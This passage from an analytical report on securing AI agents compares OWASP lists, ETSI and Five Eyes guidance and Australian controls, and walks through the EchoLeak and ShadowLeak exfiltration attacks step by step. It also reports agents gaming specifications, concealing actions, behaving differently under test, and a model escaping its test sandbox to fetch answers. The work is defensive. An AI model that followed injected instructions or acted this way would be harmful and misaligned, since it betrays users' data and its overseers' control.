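The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If Wilson is right, the models' own resistance probably isn't what keeps the incident count low. Both claims can be true if most of the protection comes from outside the model, for example from permissions that limit what a compromised agent can do. An injection could then succeed against the model without causing an incident worth recording.

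The argument over prompt injection points to a wider problem with such rankings. Miessler, a security writer who has worked on several similar projects, complains that the teams behind OWASP's Top 10 lists tend to be confused about whether they are listing risks, helping developers avoid mistakes or setting priorities for security managers. He also agrees with a questioner at one session who asked why the lists do not use data on breaches. The 2026 edition partly answers that criticism, but a rank still does not show a risk's probability, its expected loss or how far it is from the next risk on the list. Whatever its rank, excessive agency is a serious risk for an agent that makes payments and a small one for a chatbot without tools.

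The entries are also related. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges them as ways into a system, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and final impacts. Prompt injection is a way in, and excessive agency is mainly an amplifier. When an email gets the invoice agent to send 4,900 euros to a new account, the loss depends on both, so removing either would have prevented it. Prompt injection ranks first, but the company can fix the excessive agency far more reliably.

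The 2026 ranking shows that excessive agency is near the top both in practitioners' judgment and in a large set of incidents, which helps a company decide where to look first. Some of the people presenting the result also sell security products. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, and several firms quoted in OWASP's press release sponsor the project. The ranking may still be right, but these ties are another reason for someone else to examine the incident data.

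### The separate list for agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, the day after ETSI adopted its standard. More than 100 experts contributed, and the work was chaired by John Sotiropoulos, who wrote the implementation guide for the UK code on which the ETSI standard is based. According to the 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list, that list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep a memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems.

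The descriptions below follow Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The examples from the invoice agent are invented.

| Entry | What goes wrong | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | An email turns the task of paying suppliers into one of sending out their contracts |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | The agent pays one invoice eight times |
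| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | The agent finds an accountant's password in an email and edits contracts with it |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | An outside currency converter returns hostile instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | Text in an attachment makes the agent run a script on the company's server |
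| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted material changes behaviour long afterwards | A false note about a supplier's new bank stays in the agent's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | A message posing as the warehouse agent's confirms a delivery that never came |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through linked systems and grows | One wrong exchange rate distorts payments, then budgets, then orders |
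| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | An employee approves a false change of account after reading the agent's summary |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own against its operator's intentions, or conceals what it does | The agent splits a 9,000-euro invoice in two to get round the limit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical, and they name a real case for six of the ten. For ASI01, it is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use hidden prompts to extract private data. They name no case for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so the evidence for those entries looks thinner, although leaked credentials are an old and well-documented problem in ordinary software.

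Excessive agency has no separate entry here, but its causes appear in several entries, chiefly ASI02 and ASI03. Some of the other entries describe risks that are hard to manage with the older controls. ASI09 can undermine segregation of duties, because the employee who approves a payment may know only what the agent has reported. One false email can then mislead both the agent and the employee. ASI10 does not require an attacker, so a company cannot deal with it just by keeping hostile text away from the agent.

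### Least agency and least privilege

With the agentic list, OWASP also extended least privilege to what it calls least agency, the principle that an agent should have only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Least privilege governs which resources a principal can reach and what it can do with them. Least agency also governs how much the agent decides for itself, including which steps it takes, how long it continues and when it must stop for a person.

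Two versions of the invoice agent can have identical permissions, including a payment limit of 5,000 euros, and still differ in agency. In one, ordinary software fixes the sequence (read the invoice, find the contract, pay) and the model only extracts the invoice number and the amount. In the other, the model chooses the steps, repeats them when they fail and decides when it has finished. An attacker's email has far more influence over the second version, since it can affect the order and number of the agent's actions as well as the invoice number and amount.

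It is less clear whether this adds anything an assessor can test. An assessor can test least privilege by removing a permission and checking whether the agent can still do the job. If it can, the permission was unnecessary. The same test works badly for autonomy, because almost any job can still be done if a person approves every step. If the principle is taken literally, paying invoices requires no autonomy, and the company would not need an agent. Finding a sensible minimum requires someone to decide how much delay and staff time is acceptable, which the principle does not specify.

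Specific limits on autonomy are easy to test. An assessor can check that an agent stops after 20 tool calls, that it cannot start another agent, or that a change of account waits for an employee. OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption already suggests some of these limits. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry calls for spending caps and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its activity becomes abnormal. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security, speaking to ReversingLabs, added limits on agent steps and tool calls. These measures are meant to control costs, but they also contain an agent that an attacker has taken over. A daily cap on payments, which the ETSI standard does not require, is a similar limit.

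Some of least agency predates the term. If the payment system refuses a change of account until an employee has approved it, the rule amounts to a permission with a condition attached, much like the two keys of Saltzer and Schroeder's safe-deposit box. Least agency adds the question of whether a task needs an agent at all, whereas least privilege only limits what a given program may reach. Applying least agency can lead a company to choose a fixed sequence of steps instead of an agent, which removes some risks that no set of permissions would. The principle is useful to designers, but a requirement based on it would have to specify the limits before anyone could check compliance.

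### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP's September announcement also covered the donation of the Agent Control Standard (ACS), an open specification for enforcing such limits while an agent runs. According to TechIntelPro, the standard's coordinators include Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros of the security company Zenity. Lambros also led work on the 2026 LLM list with Wilson.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how companies can enforce policies through them. A hook is a point where the agent's software pauses and hands over to other code. BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* gives three examples of where hooks apply: receiving input, calling an external tool and executing code. In the invoice agent, a hook before each payment could pass the amount and contract reference to a policy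 decision point, which would allow or refuse the call. The company could keep the same policy if it moved the agent to another platform that supports the standard.

This mechanism is action-centric because the hook runs regardless of what the model outputs. It provides a place to enforce a policy but leaves the policy to the company, so a company could adopt the standard and still set no cap on payments. It is unclear how much the standard can block at present. A copy of the Agent Control Standard roadmap on GitHub, which may be out of date, lists an agent that supports "deny and modify" under version 3, while earlier versions focus mainly on instrumentation and inventories of an agent's components. If that order still holds, early adopters may be able to use the standard to record a bad payment but not yet to stop one.

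## The joint guidance of six national agencies on what agents may do

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises companies on which policies to enforce on their agents. The partners were CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal update, describes it as the first guidance specifically on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries.

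The agencies describe five groups of risk, illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario, and recommend 108 practices for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The guidance is advisory and has no equivalent of ETSI's mandatory "shall". The agencies give no measurements of how well any of the practices works.

### The five groups of risk

**Privilege.** An agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve procurement and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on this agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments.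 The agencies call this a confused deputy. The organisation detects the attack late because the audit logs record the attacker's actions as normal activity by a trusted agent. Stolen credentials have much the same effect, especially when several agents share one key that never changes.

**Design and configuration.** In this scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about the main flaw here, which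 is relying on the remembered result of an earlier check.

The **behaviour** group covers agents that misread an instruction, conceal what they have done, or show abilities nobody planned for. It includes specification gaming, for example when an agent told to maximise a server's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. It also covers cases where outsiders manipulate an agent through prompt injection or poisoned training data.

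**Structure.** In the scenario, separate agents handle planning, retrieval and execution. A small flaw in how they hand over work makes them replan repeatedly until the extra tool calls strain the system. Some parts fail, an agent invents a result, and the next agent accepts it as true. An agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. No single bug explains the outcome. The agencies also point out that a persuasive description can make an agent more likely to choose a tool, which gives attackers a reason to write such descriptions for malicious tools.

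**Accountability.** When several agents wrongly approve a payment together, investigators cannot easily tell which component or design choice caused the error. Each agent made a small part of the decision, and their logs are in different places. Rerunning the task may not help, because a model can act differently on an identical prompt. More logging helps only partly, since agents produce long, repetitive records in which the useful entries are hard to find.

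The groups overlap a good deal. The procurement scenario, for instance, is also an accountability failure because the logs are misleading. The groups are more useful for finding weaknesses in a particular system than for classifying incidents.

### The patching agent that deletes firewall logs

For the behaviour group, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches on company devices. The organisation has given it broad write access across the file system for this purpose. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch to every device and, in the same message, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the system checks only the agent's permissions, which allow the deletion. The company loses records that might have shown what the insider was doing.

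This is an odd example of a behaviour risk, because the agent understands the request and follows it. A filter for hidden instructions would probably miss the message, since nothing in it is hidden. The case is much closer to that of Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a billing file for a user who wasn't allowed to change it.

Two faults made the deletion possible. First, the agent could write to files that patching does not require. Narrower permissions would fix this, and the agencies recommend keeping agents in isolated environments "with no write access to logs". Second, the agent used its own authority for someone who lacked it. Removing access to the logs would not fix this, so the insider could still ask for another harmful change that the agent can make, such as installing an old, vulnerable version of a program.

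The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. That would have stopped the insider, provided the system recognised the request as a deletion. Checking the type of operation is safer here than checking the wording, because "clean up" could mean several things.

### Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The most restrictive advice comes in the introduction, where the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* treats this advice as the main message.

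The rest of the document is difficult to reconcile with a strict reading. The agencies observe in their first sentence that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, temporary credentials for high-impact ones, and separate domains for high-risk agents. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would need few of these measures. In their conclusion, the agencies describe low-risk tasks as a starting point and advise caution until security practices and standards mature.

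Both versions appear in later statements. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with "lower-risk use cases" before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. In a notice of 11 August, it told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and did not mention expanding later (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, differs slightly in wording but keeps the original restriction. CISA (2026) left the restriction out of the short list of recommendations in its announcement, which focuses on denying agents broad or unrestricted access.

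The agencies probably want organisations to follow the gradual version, since they would otherwise have little reason to explain how to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. But they do not define "low-risk", and companies will be tempted to define it generously. Mondaq suggests weighing the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and the company's own tolerance for risk, which leaves companies plenty of room to do so. An agent that can pay out 200,000 euros a day, like the invented invoice agent, would not be low-risk in any ordinary sense.

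Judging an agent's risk by its task can also be misleading. The August notice responded to a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant booked classes earlier than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The harm came from what the assistant could change in the booking system, even though booking a gym class seems like a low-risk task. A company assessing risk should therefore consider the worst thing an agent's tools allow as well as what people will ask it to do.

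### What the 108 practices do

The count below shows how much of the advice concerns actions, with each practice counted once by its main purpose. A practice limits actions if it would still block, delay or narrow them when an attacker dictated every word the model outputs. Identity and authentication practices are also in this group, because they help determine which requests succeed. A practice hardens the model if it changes, tests or filters what the model reads or writes. A third group holds the practices that do neither.

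| Stage | Limits actions | Hardens or tests the model | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Development | 7 | 17 | 10 | 34 |
| Deployment | 11 | 1 | 11 | 23 |
| Operation | 15 | 7 | 15 | 37 |
| All stages | 43 | 27 | 38 | 108 |

The count leaves out 14 recommendations for future work and 18 in an appendix on ordinary cyber security.

Typical limits on actions are an approved list of tools, a ban on agents changing their own privileges, and human approval before high-impact actions. The agencies also recommend dividing work between agents with different roles and checking authorisation for each request. The hardening practices include adversarial training, filters for prompt injection, and evaluations in which testers vary the agent's tools and surroundings. Of the 38 practices in neither group, 20 involve logging, monitoring or reviewing what agents do.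 The other 18 deal mostly with suppliers, governance, threat modelling and recovery from failures.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Eight of the 43 limits only verify who is making a request, or that a command or piece of code is genuine. Moving them to the last class would still leave more limits (35) than hardening practices (27). The advice to give an agent explicit "do-not-do" rules sounds like a limit, but it counts as hardening because the agencies do not say that anything outside the model enforces the rules. A second agent that checks new tasks against policy counts as a limit, although it is also a model and the same text might fool both.

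A count measures emphasis, not how well the practices work. The agencies also repeat the advice to keep permissions to a minimum, giving it once in the design stage and twice in the operation stage. Even so, 40 per cent of the practices in the joint guidance limit actions, compared with at most 7 per cent of the provisions in the ETSI standard (five of 72, leaving out its logging provision). Under the wider definition of an action-centric requirement, which includes logging and monitoring, 63 of the 108 practices in the joint guidance are action-centric.

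### Comparison with the European standard

| | ETSI EN 304 223 | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Mainly the AI system, with its data, model and inputs | Mainly the systems and records that an agent can reach, but also the agent |
| Who the adversary is | Someone who poisons data, crafts inputs or extracts information from the model | The same people, plus malicious insiders and compromised tools or agents; harm can also occur with no adversary |
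| What is checked | Data, components, and the tested security of models and systems | Identities, permissions, tool calls and high-impact actions, as well as the model's behaviour |
| When it is checked | Mostly before release, and again after major updates | Before release, then continuously, with some checks before each request or privileged call |
| Who is responsible | Developers, system operators and data custodians, usually named for each principle | Developers, vendors and operators, by stage; operators also assign responsibility for errors |
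| What counts as failure | An attack or fault that compromises the system or its data, or an unmet "shall" | A harmful or unintended action, even one that the permissions allowed, or an action nobody can explain |

The last row matters most for the patching agent. Under the ETSI standard, the organisation could argue that broad write access was "required for functionality", because patches have to go in many places. If it had also assessed the risk, it would have a reasonable case that it met the provision on permissions. The agencies treat the deletion as a failure even if no one can identify a rule that was broken.

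The two documents also differ greatly in the stages they emphasize. ETSI concentrates on design and development, whereas 60 of the agencies' 108 practices belong to deployment and operation. This follows from what each document protects. A developer can inspect a training set before release, but nobody can check a request to delete a log until it is made.

The joint guidance would help the company with the invoice agent much more than the standard did. Five of the six action-centric requirements have a reasonably close counterpart among the 108 practices. The agencies recommend hard constraints and rate limits, which match the payment limits. They also ask for minimum permissions, a policy check on each request, human approval of high-impact actions and logs that agents cannot alter. The exception is the rule that the payment tool takes the account number from the contract record, which is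 the company's best protection against a false account number. The company would still have to devise that rule itself, because the nearest practice is to confirm critical details against several sources, and an agent might do that by reading two emails from the same fraudster.

The documents also differ in authority. An assessor can test a company against the provisions of the ETSI standard, while the joint guidance does not specify how many of its 108 practices are enough. The agencies list the ETSI standard among their further resources, so they evidently expect organisations to use the two together.

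### Which requirements on the model remain

Limits on actions are meant to hold even when the model fails, but the agencies still want the model protected, and a quarter of their practices harden or test it. They recommend rewarding a model for meeting security constraints as well as for completing its task. Training in simulated environments lets it learn the consequences of an action without causing them. The practices also include input validation and injection filters, which the agencies say can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

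The main reason to keep these measures is that limits apply equally to good and bad uses of a permission. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice agent 30 emails a day, each requesting 4,900 euros for a new account, and the payment tool accepts any account number. If one email in ten works, the company loses an average of 14,700 euros a day. A better filter that lets only one in a hundred succeed cuts this to 1,470 euros. The payment caps don't stop any of these payments. But if the attacker sends 10,000 emails, about a hundred get past the better filter, and only the daily cap limits the loss. These figures are invented, but they show why the company needs both the filter and the caps.

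The agencies also advise organisations to use evaluation when deciding whether to give an agent more access or take some away. A company that stopped testing its model would have little basis for that decision. Several of the outside controls also need hardening because they contain models themselves, such as the second agent that checks tasks and the machine learning filters that detect prohibited behaviour.

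A July statement by the Australian Signals Directorate gives some support to this. It concerned a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution to the test. The agency stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and it recommended "strong model alignment" alongside security controls. This shows that the agency still relies on safeguards around the model, though it is unknown whether they would have prevented the break-in.

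The aim of the requirements on the model has changed. The agencies' hardening practices address how the model behaves when it has tools. None of the 108 practices specifically addresses the theft of weights, membership inference or model inversion, all of which ETSI covers, so a company that trains a model on its customers' records still needs the older requirements. A company that rents a model can do little about its weights or training and has to rely on filters, testing and the supplier.

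Testing the model by itself is also no longer enough. A harness is the software that plans a model's work and connects it to tools. In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to capability as the model. Mid-tier models in a good harness can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. A company that finds a modest model harmless by itself may get a different result once the model has a planner, several tools and other agents to work with. The joint guidance already recommends testing agents under such changes.

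Evaluation remains unreliable despite these measures. The agencies acknowledge that agents may behave differently when tested and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They describe reliable validation of agent security as nearly impossible when evaluations have such gaps. Hardening can make failures rarer, but a company still cannot learn from it how severe the worst failure will be.

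### Existing frameworks or a new discipline

The agencies mainly argue that organisations should handle agent security "within established cyber security frameworks" and not as a separate discipline. They argue that agents are IT systems, which run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the usual threats. As a company builds agents into its business, it becomes harder to separate AI risks from other risks. A single framework also means one incident process and the same people in charge. ETSI similarly defines AI security as a subset of cyber security.

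However, the agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for human actors "do not always translate effectively" to agents, that the relevant standards are immature, and that the security tools are incomplete. They also consider it insufficient to analyse a system one component at a time, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harmful interactions between components. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says on the web page introducing the guidance that agents bring risks that differ from those of traditional software.

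The agencies seem to overstate their admission that existing catalogues of threats focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They cite OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications as an example, but OWASP had published a separate list for agents five months before the guidance, and the agencies include it in their further resources.

Whether the claim is consistent with the other admissions depends on what it means. It could mean that the people and processes that already manage cyber security should also manage agents, or that the controls in existing frameworks are sufficient. The agencies' scenarios support the first meaning better than the second. Established controls would have prevented most of the damage in three of them: narrower permissions for the procurement agent, fresh authorisation checks for the support agent, and protected logs for the patching agent. They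 would have helped less with the agents that feed each other false results or the payment error that nobody can trace, where every agent might have had exactly the permissions it needed.

The appendix lists cyber security measures, described in its title as "prerequisites" for using agents, including credentials that expire when a job is complete and privileges that shrink to fit each sub-task. So here too the agencies regard some of the most useful limits on agents as things a well-run organisation should already have. An organisation that lacks them mostly needs to catch up on ordinary security to adopt agents safely.

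Australia has since given the claim a practical test. The Australian Signals Directorate maintains the Information Security Manual, a large set of controls for IT systems in general. In March 2026 it added a principle that makes boards or executive committees accountable for AI, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) lists 44 new controls, of which seven are specifically about agents:

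- Each agent has its own identity, separate from those of staff and other agents.
- The organisation keeps a register of its agents.
- The register records each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions, and the data it can reach.
- An agent has only the tools, functions and permissions that its purpose requires.
- A tool call needs the permission of both the user who invoked the agent and the agent's current task.
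- Content from outside remains untrusted throughout processing and cannot change the agent's instructions, permissions or approval rules.
- The organisation logs tool calls, external requests and outputs centrally.

The last four come under the heading "Excessive agency", OWASP's term. The directorate also strengthened an existing control on human approval. AI applications are now to require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, whereas previously they were to flag actions that the organisation had defined as risky.

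The control on tool calls deals with the second fault in the patching scenario. It limits the agent to actions that both the user and the task allow, so an insider who is not allowed to delete firewall logs cannot get the agent to delete them. The control helps less with the invoice agent, because no user invokes it and only the task limits its permissions. The control on outside content can be only partly enforced, because software can stop an email from changing a permission but cannot reliably stop it from overriding a model's instructions.

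These additions are good evidence that an existing framework can cover agents. A security team that already uses the manual can apply the new controls without setting up a separate programme. But the agency that led the joint guidance also writes the manual, so the evidence is not independent. It is also too early to know how well the controls work.

A less conspicuous change in the same update supports the admission about human governance. The Australian Signals Directorate replaced "users" with "human users" in 37 existing controls. It gives no reason, but as worded, these controls no longer apply to an agent with a user account. One of them covers the evidence of identity that people provide when they request or reset credentials. An agent cannot provide evidence such as a passport, but the new controls on agent identities and short-lived credentials serve a similar purpose. An organisation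 that runs agents would have to check whether each of the other 36 has an equivalent for agents, needs one, or never made sense for them.

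## Least privilege and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

All the guidance discussed so far recommends least privilege in some form, although ETSI applies it only loosely to what a finished system may do. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of the principle because Copilot had few permissions that its users would have wanted to remove. Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers questions using its user's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending the user one email.

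### How a received email could make data leave

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from published material and ran no tests of their own. Copilot could read the user's mail and any file that the user could open. When the user asked a question, the software searched this material for relevant passages and added them to the model's prompt. An outsider's email could be one of those passages, since anybody can write to an employee. The attack then had five steps:

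1. The email contained instructions for Copilot, phrased like an ordinary request to the person receiving it. Microsoft's filter for detecting prompt injection missed them.
2. The user later asked Copilot about something at work. The software retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions by putting confidential details inside a web address in its answer.
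3. A second filter should have removed outside links from the answer, but it did not recognise one way of writing them.
4. The answer presented the address as the location of an image. The user's program tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer, and loading it meant sending out the address with the details inside.
5. The program accepted images only from approved sites. One approved site belonged to Microsoft Teams and ran a service that would fetch any address it received, so the data reached the attacker through Microsoft's own service.

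The user did not have to click anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen a broken image at most.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. According to the copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, customers did not need to act, and nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from outside content. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Stripping links and images closes one route of attack, but restricting external messages goes further because Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email it never reads.

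*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scored it as a flaw that an attacker can exploit without an account or any help from the user.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a product in real use, but as far as Microsoft knows, only researchers used it to extract data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, where an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link, so EchoLeak was new because it worked without a click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another command injection flaw in Copilot from October 2025, also rated 9.3 and also unexploited.

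### Whether any of the permissions was excessive

Under least privilege, a reviewer checks whether the task needs each permission. The table lists the verdicts for EchoLeak, some of which are debatable.

| What Copilot or the software around it could do | Why someone would want it | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|
| Read email from outsiders | To summarise the inbox | No |
| Read every file the user can open | To answer questions about any of the user's work | Not for the job as a whole, though any one question needs far less |
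| Use both in one answer | To compare a customer's request with an internal plan | Sometimes |
| Put links in answers | To point to the source documents | Only for outside addresses |
| Load images without asking | To show charts and pictures | Only for outside addresses |
| Fetch any address through Teams | To preview links in Teams | Not for Teams, but Copilot had no need of it |

Copilot's read permissions were the ones valuable to an attacker, but they are hard to fault because Copilot would be of little use without access to mail and files. It also had no more access than its user, as OWASP recommends to prevent the confused deputy problem. This limit did not help here, because the user was entitled to see everything the attacker wanted.

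The excess was in the last three rows, though strictly speaking no one had given Copilot these permissions. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, so a reviewer checking its tools would have found no way for it to send data to a stranger. Data could leave through a display feature and a service belonging to another product. A review of permissions has to include everything that happens automatically to a model's output, which is easy to forget when the output is only text on a screen.

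To steal data this way, an attacker needs Copilot to be able to read outsiders' emails, read private files and send data out. If Copilot can't send data out, the attacker can distort its answers but learns nothing from them. If it can't read outside text, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it can't read private files, it has nothing worth stealing. A reviewer who considers each ability separately can therefore have a good reason to approve each one and still make the theft possible.

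Checking tool combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is easier to sort tools by what they expose and forbid certain combinations, as Meta's Rule of Two does.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a crafted email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The agent needed to read mail and browse the web to do its job. Because the web request came from the provider's servers, the user's company might have found no trace of it on its own network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

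Reddy and Gujral say Copilot breached least privilege when it retrieved the attacker's email into an internal context. But most of the damage came later, and for those steps they cite a different control from NIST's catalogue, information flow enforcement, which governs where data may go after someone has legitimately read it. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This seems right, but the rule restricts which sources Copilot may combine, and it would block some legitimate uses. For example, an employee who asks whether a new customer's request fits the project plan needs Copilot to use both the customer's email and the plan.

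### Why a model does not keep instructions apart from data

The five steps of EchoLeak depended on the model treating an email as instructions. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, explains this weakness in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. He thinks many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, which they know how to prevent.

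The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query, in which a website's program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. This works because a database processes commands and data differently.

A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's request and the hidden sentence are both text that affects the prediction. Developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, or mark outside text so that it stands out. David C thinks these measures are worthwhile because they make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He concludes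 that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

The official records of EchoLeak use the older vocabulary. Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability catalogue, which GCVE reproduces, classes it as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. In SQL injection, these are characters such as quotation marks, which a program can look for. The EchoLeak email consisted of ordinary sentences, so it had no such characters to neutralise. The classification describes the effect well enough but implies a repair that isn't available.

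David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy, but its programmers could have fixed it by attaching the right authority to each file it wrote. Copilot used its user's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions, and nothing inside the model reliably recorded whose instructions they were. The fix therefore has to be outside the model, in ordinary software that limits what the system can do.

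He gives two rules. The first is to estimate the harm from an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. The second, which he takes from an online discussion, is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under the second rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal files while it was reading the outsider's email. This would have made EchoLeak impossible, but it would also have prevented some useful answers that combine internal files with outside email.

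### How often injections succeed in tests

If injections almost never succeeded, a company might reasonably accept the remaining risk and leave permissions broad. The best-known early measurements of their success rate come from the US AI Safety Institute, which made them in January 2025. They are now out of date because they concern a model released in October 2024. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now publishes them under its own name.

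The institute used AgentDojo, a set of tests developed at ETH Zurich that simulate office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. Each test combines a legitimate task with an attacker's task hidden in something the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. In an example from UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo*, the user asks the agent to summarise an article a colleague posted and send the summary to another colleague. One of the attacker's tasks in the same environment is to copy messages from all channels to an outside website.

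CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes two experiments on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then designed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system. Any test that uses a fixed set of attacks can therefore mislead, because a model can resist those attacks and still be very weak against somebody who prepares for it.

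The second experiment covered five attack tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently, while others failed at first only by chance.

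CAISI later helped analyse a much larger public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 per cent of the time. Participants placed text in one email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent perform a particular harmful action and usually hide this from the user in its final answer, as the EchoLeak email did.

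Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that the models differed considerably and that more capable models were not uniformly harder to attack. A company can therefore reduce its risk by choosing its model carefully. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models were in the competition, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

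The 81 per cent figure is the rate for one attack that skilled testers had perfected, while the 3 per cent figure includes every failed idea that anyone tried, so the difference between them does not show a fall. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the 44 attacks in their collection that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time.

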